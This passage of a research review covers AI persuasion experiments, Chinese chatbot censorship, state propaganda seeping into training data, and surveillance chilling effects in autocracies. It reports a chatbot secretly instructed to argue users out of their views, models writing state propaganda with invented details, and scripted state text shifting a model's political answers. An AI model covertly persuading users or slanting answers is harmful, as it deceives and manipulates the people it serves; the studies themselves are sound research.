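The small American effect may be the most relevant to a dictatorship. By 2024 Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, so few facts about him were likely to be new to them. Similarly, people who have lived under the same ruler for twenty years are probably harder to persuade about that ruler than about, say, housing policy.

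### Chatbots against champion debaters

Newer models have also been more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with several groups of people in text chats about British policy issues. The control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political.

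| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 14 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching let them study what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not clearly make them better.

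AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, which suggests that its style of argument was no more persuasive than theirs. A government could already have had much the same effect with paid commentators, but it would have needed one for every citizen it was talking to.

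People were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. In a democracy, a rival, a journalist or another chatbot might correct those claims later, but a state that controls the news can prevent those corrections.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports a similar result, with about a third of the effect remaining after more than a month.

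The debater study has the longest follow-up. Five to ten months after their conversation, 2,782 people rated the same statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. So a nine- or fourteen-minute chat with an AI can still have a small effect months later, but about 85 percent of the initial change disappears.

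A government would therefore have to keep repeating the conversations. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone 10 points, and 40 percent of the total shift remains by the next one. The shift would eventually level off at about 17 points after each conversation, falling to about 7 before the next. That could decide an election, but many firm opponents would remain opposed. The calculation assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful if new information persuades people.

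### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did after talking to a chatbot. They asked almost 15,000 British adults to give their name and email address to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

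The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. Giving people information worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and changed behaviour mostly among those who already did.

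This suggests a different use for a regime's chatbots from the one usually described in the scenario. They might be better at getting loyal citizens to attend a rally or report a neighbour than at winning over critics. But signing a petition is voluntary and takes little effort, and the participants could close the window at any time. Obeying a government often means doing something unpleasant because refusing would be worse, and a threat is usually enough to make people do it, without persuading them first.

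The debater study's fundraising results are another reason for caution. Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. But about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### When nobody asked for an argument

Participants in all these experiments were paid to discuss politics with a stranger, and those in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to daily life. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it for ordinary tasks such as planning trips.

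After four weeks, the researchers secretly told one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do so only when the subject fitted naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. The other groups used a normal chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

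Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while a single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, hidden persuasion had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

This is partly because politics seldom comes up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, although the researchers had picked a subject with many openings and added features to create more. Four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it. Even those who did get an argument changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, probably because a passing mention is a weak argument. The effect showed no sign of growing from week to week, and users with more openings for the subject were no more persuaded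 than others.

This is the best evidence so far against Amodei's fear that a personal AI agent could gradually shape all of someone's opinions, but it is not conclusive. The chatbot was instructed to be discreet, it pushed only one policy, and two months is much shorter than the years Amodei has in mind. Still, if small nudges accumulated quickly, some effect should have appeared within two months.

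Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A government that had banned every other chatbot could use its own to argue openly and often without worrying, as a company would, about losing users.

Open argument has its own problem, because people would know the chatbot belonged to the state. Noticing an attempt at persuasion doesn't seem to protect people much, since the open conversation about basic income was obviously meant to persuade and still did. But people are less persuaded by a chatbot they see as politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). A ministry's chatbot might therefore be less convincing than the apparently neutral ones in the experiments, especially to the people the ministry most wants to convince.

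### AI in real propaganda

Propagandists already use AI to produce more articles. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and switched to AI writing tools. They compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the switch. The site roughly doubled its output, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and readers found its articles as persuasive and credible as before.

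Doubling output without lowering quality is a real gain for a small operation. But the study doesn't show that twice as many people believed the articles, or even read them. In 2023, Russia's much larger Doppelganger campaign also experimented with AI, and CyberScoop reported that analysts at Meta had not seen real users spread its fake news sites much. Foreign propagandists have to compete for attention, while a government addressing its own citizens can put its articles at the top of every news app.

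AI companies could refuse to help with state propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. The prompts did not say where the claims came from or whether they were true. Claude Haiku 4.5 promoted the claim in 9 percent of its responses, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.5 percent, and Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, in about 91 percent. Ministral models often added invented details that made the claim worse. Some of the more cautious models scored well partly because they avoided all political posts, including harmless ones.

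These refusals matter less to a state than to an amateur, because a state needs only one capable model that doesn't refuse, which it can download and run privately. This might also take little computing power. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, researchers made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose its replies.

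### State media inside chatbots

Propaganda can also influence people indirectly, through the text that companies use to train chatbots. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this in China in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Chinese Communist Party's study app. Then they searched for overlapping passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models.

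About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of them by blocking official websites.

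The team tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, whose original training included little Chinese, on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text had weaker effects. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democracy.

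Commercial models, including American ones, show signs of the same influence. The team asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had assistants judge them without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese to be friendlier to Beijing 75 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the two answers about equally often.

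In a comparison of 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments with little press freedom more favourably when people asked in the local language. This is weaker evidence, since countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Solomon Messing, a member of the team, later repeated the main tests on current models and found that the pattern remained and that newer models had memorised more of the state's phrases.

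State propaganda can enter AI training data without anyone planning it, because state media publish a great deal of free, repetitive text, while censors delete the alternatives and many independent newspapers charge for access. Governments now have a reason to put it there deliberately, and developers have a reason to remove it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a European model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training text.

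It is unclear how much a friendlier answer influences the reader. The hidden-persuasion experiment suggests that a slight slant in passing has little effect. A slanted answer to a direct question about politics is a stronger test, because the user asked for an answer and has no reason to expect an attempt to persuade them.

### What Chinese chatbots won't discuss

Leaving things out is easier to measure than slant. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. A "completely inaccurate" answer here is one that leaves out the key facts or gets them wrong. In Chinese, the results were:

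| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% |

One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A false answer like this could be worse than a refusal, because someone who gets no answer knows that something is missing.

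Chinese training text explains part of the gap, since all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger than the difference between languages, and it narrowed on less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the most open of the Chinese models, also predates the August 2023 rules that require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu think regulation is a likely cause but say their comparison cannot prove it.

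In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical political requests and changed only the country. Chinese models refused much more often when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign or imaginary place. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and they often refused to help even with peaceful pro-government rallies. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues found in 2013 that China's human censors also targeted collective action more than criticism, though the models are less precise and also refuse some harmless criticism.

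Chinese models are also selective about propaganda. In Quelle and colleagues' tests, all but one of them were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write posts about factually grounded claims critical of China than about harmless claims.

Much of this censorship may happen in the service around a model, which a company can change without retraining the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 purely financial questions when researchers used its maker's service, but answered all 20 through an intermediary. Some of the refused questions concerned a liquor company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping, which might explain those refusals, but six were about Nintendo. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers on China, but the version hosted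 by Amazon did not.

Foreign users can therefore sometimes avoid the censorship by choosing a different host. Most people in China use the official services, so those services' filters matter much more to them than the information in the underlying model.

### Students who were offered the free internet

Censorship is much easier if people don't want the forbidden information. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with an experiment on about 1,800 university students in Beijing. China blocks many foreign news sites, and roughly two-thirds of the students received free software to access them. For four months, the researchers also encouraged some of these students to visit the blocked sites by sending them newsletters and paid quizzes whose answers could be found there. They followed all the students for 18 months.

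Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students who were offered only the software never used it, and hardly any of those who did use it spent time on blocked news sites. Students who also received encouragement started reading these sites and continued after the payments stopped.

The reading made the students 42 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64 percent more likely to consider studying abroad, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government. Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, reports that the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile across everything the researchers measured. The change was moderate, but it lasted much better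 than the effect of a single chat with an AI.

The paper's subtitle asks whether Chinese censorship resembles *1984* or *Brave New World*, and the first result fits *Brave New World* better. A government can leave some gaps in its firewall if most people would rather watch videos than use them. Control by distraction also takes few resources, because the state doesn't have to identify or frighten anyone. Chen and Yang found that students shared little of what they learned with others, and they calculate that the system could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access.

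The second result is that the students' lack of interest was not permanent. They hadn't looked for foreign news partly because, after years of censorship, they had little idea what they were missing. "We need to tell people where to look," David Yang told the American Economic Association. A foreign chatbot could help by answering an idle question about Hong Kong in a few seconds, but a state-approved chatbot could give a pleasant, wrong answer to the same question before the user thought of looking elsewhere.

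The students were unusually educated and might have been more interested in foreign news than other people, or more cautious about being seen reading it. The main political changes were in their beliefs and plans. A government that wants its critics to leave may even welcome the students' wish to emigrate.

### Could a state persuade a captive audience?

The persuasion experiments may overstate what a government could do, because their participants were paid for their attention. In ordinary life people ignore political messages, and the hidden-persuasion study shows how much that can matter. The experiments could also understate a totalitarian government's power. Participants were free to leave and afterwards went back to a world full of other opinions, whereas such a government could make the conversations compulsory and remove the other opinions.

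Generating persuasive AI conversations for a large population would be inexpensive. Seven replies of 300 words come to about 2,800 tokens, so at $0.50 per million tokens, writing one conversation for each of 10 million people would cost about $14,000. Attention is scarcer than money here, since at nine minutes each, those conversations would take 1.5 million hours of people's time.

Controlling every source would probably help a state more than repeating its message. Some of the persuasive effect in the follow-up studies may have faded because people heard the other side again, which they would not in a closed country. Chen and Yang's results also suggest that reading outside news regularly can undo some of what people have learned from domestic media. Blocking outside news therefore protects existing beliefs, even if it doesn't create new ones.

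A state would find it harder to persuade people with a chatbot that only repeats its propaganda. The chatbots in these experiments persuaded people by telling them things they hadn't heard, and a citizen who watches state television every evening has already heard most of the government's case. People could also easily check some claims without a free press, such as a claim that food is plentiful. A state chatbot might be most persuasive about distant matters, such as a foreign country's intentions, and least persuasive about things people see for themselves, such as the price of bread.

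Compulsory conversations would also encourage cheating. Users of Xuexi Qiangguo ran scripts to earn their daily points, and a citizen could similarly have an AI agent talk to the government's chatbot and pretend to be gradually persuaded. A more careful citizen would talk to the chatbot in person and pretend to be convinced. Participants in the experiments had no reason to lie about their views afterwards. Under a government that punished the wrong answer, the same before-and-after ratings would show large shifts toward the official view even if nobody had changed their mind.

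## Experiments and surveys on how people behave when watched

A citizen who pretends that a state chatbot has convinced him does so because someone is watching. Chilling effects are harder to observe than this pretense, because people leave no record of the jokes they don't post or the pages they don't open, so researchers have to estimate how people would have behaved if nobody had been watching.

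Researchers can ask people whether surveillance has changed their behaviour. The Intercept (2016) cites a survey by the writers' association PEN America in which one in six writers said they had curbed what they wrote. But if such reports were enough, anyone could establish a chilling effect just by claiming one, as the legal scholar Daniel Solove has pointed out. Better evidence comes from comparing people's behaviour before and after they learn about surveillance, or from experiments that remind only some participants of it.

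### Wikipedia after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers published the first of Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA's monitoring of the internet. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney looked for a change in what people read afterwards. He took 48 topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a US government list of terrorism-related keywords. He counted monthly views of the matching English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million views in all.

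Average monthly views were 19 percent lower after the leaks. That comparison doesn't account for any existing trend, so Penney fitted one line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. The gap between the lines showed an immediate drop of about a third. Part of the drop came from one article, on Hamas, whose readership had jumped during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and jumped again in July 2014. Without that article, the immediate drop was about 24 percent, and views went from rising before the leaks to falling after them.

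However, views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15 percent that month, leaving only about 9 points that surveillance might explain. That is still more than the 5 percent fall Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found in Google searches for sensitive terms.

Penney also compared 30 of the most sensitive articles with articles on less sensitive subjects. Views of the sensitive articles fell by about 26 percent, while views of articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge", fell by 2 percent. Views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by 7 or 19 percent, depending on the statistical method. Neither of those two figures was statistically significant, but 19 percent is close enough to 26 to raise some doubt about the comparison.

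The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, notes that Penney counted only views from desktop computers at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move could explain some of the later decline in views, though not the sudden drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, in which case part of the drop was a return to normal.

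Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the middle. Some readers probably did avoid these topics, but the evidence for a permanent effect is weak because the data end 14 months after the leaks.

### Reminding people of surveillance

An experiment can rule out bombings and other coincidental events as explanations. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles over six weeks. Each article covered a sensitive subject, and the researchers randomly decided whether a participant got a version about data collection. For example, one version of a story about abortion bans in the United States described women deleting period-tracking apps because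 they feared how others might use the data.

After reading about data collection, people felt less comfortable sharing an opinion on the subject, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to search for information about it or answer a personal question.

These effects are small, and they didn't clearly accumulate. People who happened to get more of the surveillance stories were less comfortable searching, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. Participants' comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, more than a surveillance story lowered it. They may have been getting used to the study, or to the idea of surveillance.

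Swiss police don't arrest people for criticising the government. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, ran a similar test in Kazakhstan, where the state has repeatedly used mass surveillance tools on internet traffic. In November 2023, 5,025 people said whether protests for political change, help for Russia against sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were justified. Beforehand, one group read that the government might be able to see what they did online, a second read that encryption protected their answers, and a third read neither message.

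The warning raised the share who chose "prefer not to answer" by 3.3 percentage points, mostly because of the question about protests. It had no effect on answers to a harmless question about working hours. The promise of encryption did not affect any of the answers.

About 30 percent of people refused to answer the political questions even without a warning, so the experiment measured only how much a warning adds to existing caution. Penney has said that surveillance is shaping "the baseline of how we live", according to Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026). If he is right, such an experiment can't detect most of the damage, because surveillance has already shaped how the comparison group behaves.

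The warning had the most effect on people who follow foreign media, whose refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. They were otherwise more willing to answer, so a reminder of surveillance may silence the people who would have said the most.

### Informers, software and supervisors

People may also react differently to a human watcher than to a computer. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, tested this on 539 students at two Chinese universities. Xu asked them to imagine that their university had moved them to a worse dormitory without a refund, and that students were planning to complain to the Ministry of Education. Some then read that the university was using student informers, some that it was monitoring students digitally, and some that it would not know who took part.

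The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading this:

| | Informers | Digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0 to 10) | Down 1.4 | Down 0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0 to 10) | Down 1.4 | No clear change |
| Share of students they expected to join | Down 17.9 points | Down 15.8 points |

Students expected almost as small a protest under digital surveillance as under informers, but digital surveillance did less harm to their trust in each other, and Xu detected no harm to their opinion of the university. Their own reluctance to join depended more on how many others they expected to join than on trust, as Kuran's theory of hidden opposition would predict. A ruler who can afford the software could therefore deter protest with less damage to trust than informers would cause. The effect may be smaller in practice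 because the comparison group was guaranteed anonymity, which Chinese students don't normally get.

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people minded being monitored by algorithms more than by humans. In four experiments with 1,195 participants in total, people recalled being under surveillance, came up with ideas while a human or an algorithm monitored them, or imagined working in a call centre. Those under algorithmic surveillance generally felt less free and criticised the monitoring more. They also did worse at producing ideas, and in two of the experiments they said they were more likely to resist. People minded algorithmic surveillance less when its purpose was to help them improve rather than evaluate them.

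The two studies' findings may differ because the human watchers differ. Xu's is a fellow student who betrays people for a reward, while Schlund and Zitek's is more like an ordinary supervisor. People may well prefer software to a friend who informs on them, but not to a reasonable supervisor. If so, a state could replace informers with AI without much protest, but might cause more resentment by replacing an official who listened to excuses.

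### From a notice to an arrest

Some tests have found no chilling effect. Festic and colleagues list several, including an experiment in which Stubenvoll and Binder taught 500 Austrian students about data collection and saw no significant change in their behaviour. In a better-known experiment from 2006, Melissa Bateson and colleagues reported that people put nearly three times as much money in an honesty box when a picture of eyes hung above it. But when Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined many such experiments in 2017, they found that pictures of eyes did not make people more generous.

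No ethics board would let researchers threaten participants with arrest, so the experiments use much weaker threats. Xu's students faced at most an interrogation and a demerit at an imaginary university. The experiments probably understate how much people fear the police. They could also overstate the effect of routine surveillance, because participants read the warning just before answering, whereas a camera on a lamp post is easy to forget.

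Hong Kong's national security law carried a real threat of prison. Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 residents before and after it came into effect and found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but those who were afraid guarded their privacy more and became more politically active. This result is surprising and deserves some suspicion, because the most frightened people may have avoided the survey or lied in it.

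Researchers can learn little about a crisis from a survey. An effect of three percentage points on a questionnaire would not have helped anyone predict the huge protests against corruption and inequality that broke out in Kazakhstan in January 2022, less than two years before Karpa's experiment. The protests happened despite years of online monitoring. The authorities arrested thousands of people, and hundreds died.

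### Can morals change under surveillance?

Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney argue in a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security that societies change their morals partly because some people break the old rules. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Later they were still illegal but more people accepted them, and eventually the law changed too. During the middle period, a counterculture could experiment and let everyone else see the results. Schneier and Penney fear that this period will never happen if AI detects every offence and fines the offender at once.

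The arithmetic supports them. Someone who breaks a rule once a week has a 5 percent chance of getting caught in a year if the police catch 1 in 1,000 offences. If the police catch 1 in 10, the chance is over 99 percent, and few people would start using marijuana at that risk.

But several movements grew under heavy surveillance:

- The FBI tapped Martin Luther King's phones and in 1964 sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act that year and the Voting Rights Act in 1965.
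- Poland's Solidarity attracted about 10 million members within roughly a year of its founding in 1980, although the secret police had informers throughout the country. Xu cites research by Hager and Krakowski suggesting that surveillance by informers can even provoke protests.
- Gay and lesbian groups in East Germany met in Protestant churches in the 1980s, and the Stasi planted informers among them. In 1988 parliament voted to abolish the unequal age of consent.

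Schneier and Penney mention the FBI and the Stasi but consider their methods too archaic to be precedents. They are partly right, because the FBI could listen to King but could not imprison him for what he said, and the Polish police could not arrest 10 million people. These movements survived surveillance that did not lead to automatic punishment. The examples also include only movements that succeeded, and leave out any that the police stopped early.

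Iran's camera-based warnings to unveiled women are a closer test, and they failed largely because there were too many offenders to punish. Someone smoking marijuana alone at home is not protected by numbers in this way, so the essay's argument is stronger for private offences than for public ones.

People can also change a law without breaking it. California legalised medical marijuana by referendum in 1996, and people who had never used the drug could vote for it. AI enforcement would therefore harm moral progress most in countries where people can't openly argue that a rule is wrong.

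### Why many Chinese people approve

*China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) found that about 80 percent of the Chinese internet users surveyed approved of social credit and only about 1 percent disapproved. Support was strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people, the groups one might expect to value their privacy most.

Good Authority, a political science website, offers two explanations. These people gain most from perks such as renting a car without a deposit, and many respondents wanted protection from cheats. In the survey, 76 percent said that a lack of trust in Chinese society was a problem.

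Supporters of China's social credit systems may also have heard only the good side. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) told some of 750 university students that the government could use social credit for repression. This lowered support by 12 percent, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. Telling students that the system maintains social order did not raise support, perhaps because they already knew the official case. Only 2.8 percent of the 650 state media reports the team analysed, or about 18, included anything negative.

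The team also surveyed 2,028 internet users and found more support among those who had learned about social credit from state media. They may have trusted the government more to begin with, so the experiment is better evidence. But a fall of 12 percent means that most of the support remained after people heard the bad news.

Approval also depends on the kind of surveillance. Chen and Zhan (2025, *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*) ran two experiments with more than 2,000 Chinese internet users and found that people largely accepted cameras in streets and housing compounds but were much less supportive of phone monitoring. Support fell further when participants read that the state wanted to monitor the whole population and repress dissidents. Reading private messages, which language models have made cheap, is therefore part of the least popular kind of surveillance.

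A comparison by Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel found that people in China accepted facial recognition most and people in Germany least, with Britain and the United States in between. Kostka (2023), in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, returned to the same four countries and argued that such studies had overlooked a small but significant group of doubters.

However, the comparison is reliable only if people answered honestly. According to Karpa, 60.6 percent of people in China say the government should have the right to monitor everyone's emails and other online messages, compared with 31.6 percent in Kazakhstan. Someone who believes the government already reads everything might say yes because it seems safer.

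### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit a view without revealing it individually. Suppose researchers want to know how many people support a country's leader. They divide 2,000 people at random into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I like football", and each person reports only how many they agree with. The second group sees the same three plus "I support the leader". The results might be:

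- First group's average: 1.50 statements
- Second group's average: 2.15 statements
- Difference: 0.65, so about 65 percent support the leader

Someone in the second group who answers "two" does not reveal which two statements they agree with. This protection fails for anyone who agrees with all four statements or none, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them. The method is also imprecise, and with groups of this size the true figure could easily be 8 points higher or lower.

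In 2020 researchers put both kinds of question to people across China, in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each:

| | Asked directly (June) | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| Think the government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| Think China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |
| Would not protest, for fear of repression | 8% of those who would not protest | Nearly 40% of everyone |

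Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects other list experiments. In most of them, an estimated 62 to 77 percent of people trust or support the national leadership. So surveys that ask openly may overstate support by 20 or 30 percentage points, but most people in China still seem to support the leadership. If people exaggerated as much about social credit, true approval would be 50 or 60 percent rather than Kostka's 80. They may exaggerate less, though, because a scheme against cheats and debtors is safer to criticize than Xi Jinping.

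Not every study finds a large gap. One of the earliest Chinese list experiments, by Wenfang Tang, found a difference of only about 4 points, though critics say some of its harmless statements were too easy to check. *In Search of Self-Censorship* calls the evidence on preference falsification limited, and cites a list experiment in Russia that found that Vladimir Putin's popularity was mostly real. List experiments can err in either direction. People may lose count in a longer list, which makes a leader look less popular than he is, while nervous people may not trust the list and still give the safe answer.

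### How people adapt

People who don't want to stay silent can change how they speak. In China a "collective walk" is a common euphemism for a protest. When censors restricted discussion of the #MeToo movement in 2018, women posted pictures of a bowl of rice and a rabbit, because the Chinese words for "rice bunny" sound like "me too".

Others move to safer channels. Rosso and colleagues found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose sharply after Snowden's leaks. In Xu's experiment, digital surveillance made students less willing to complain online but hardly affected what they would say to fellow students. Hobbs and Roberts found that blocking a website can backfire, because people who get software to reach it can then read everything else the government has blocked.

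These methods help people keep their opinions, but they also hide those opinions from strangers who might join a protest. Only about 11 percent of Karpa's participants in Kazakhstan used a virtual private network, the usual tool for getting around internet blocks.

Many people get used to surveillance, as Chen and Zhan's earlier work on everyday rule-following suggested, and this may be partly why they accept street cameras. Getting used to cameras may make people less obedient, but it also makes them less likely to object when the police connect the same cameras to an AI system.

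### Approval, fear or indifference?

Fear best explains why people in China don't protest. When asked directly in June 2020, 64 percent of respondents said they would not join a protest. The list experiment suggests that nearly 40 percent of all respondents would stay away out of fear, which would be about six in ten of those who would not protest. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of question, but it is far above the 8 percent who admitted to being afraid.

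Approval better explains why people accept social credit, because most of the students' support remained after they learned how the government could misuse it. Indifference probably matters most for street cameras, which require nothing of people and rarely seem to affect them. Indifference can't explain the Kazakh results, since people who didn't care would have answered the question about protests with or without a warning.

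The same person can also approve of surveillance and fear it. Reason, an American magazine, reports that in a 2016 experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, people who thought government surveillance of their online activity was necessary were less likely to comment online, even when they believed most people agreed with them. Karpa suggests that people may approve of surveillance as a way of coping with the stress of living under it. If so, some of the approval in these surveys comes from fear and might disappear if the fear did.
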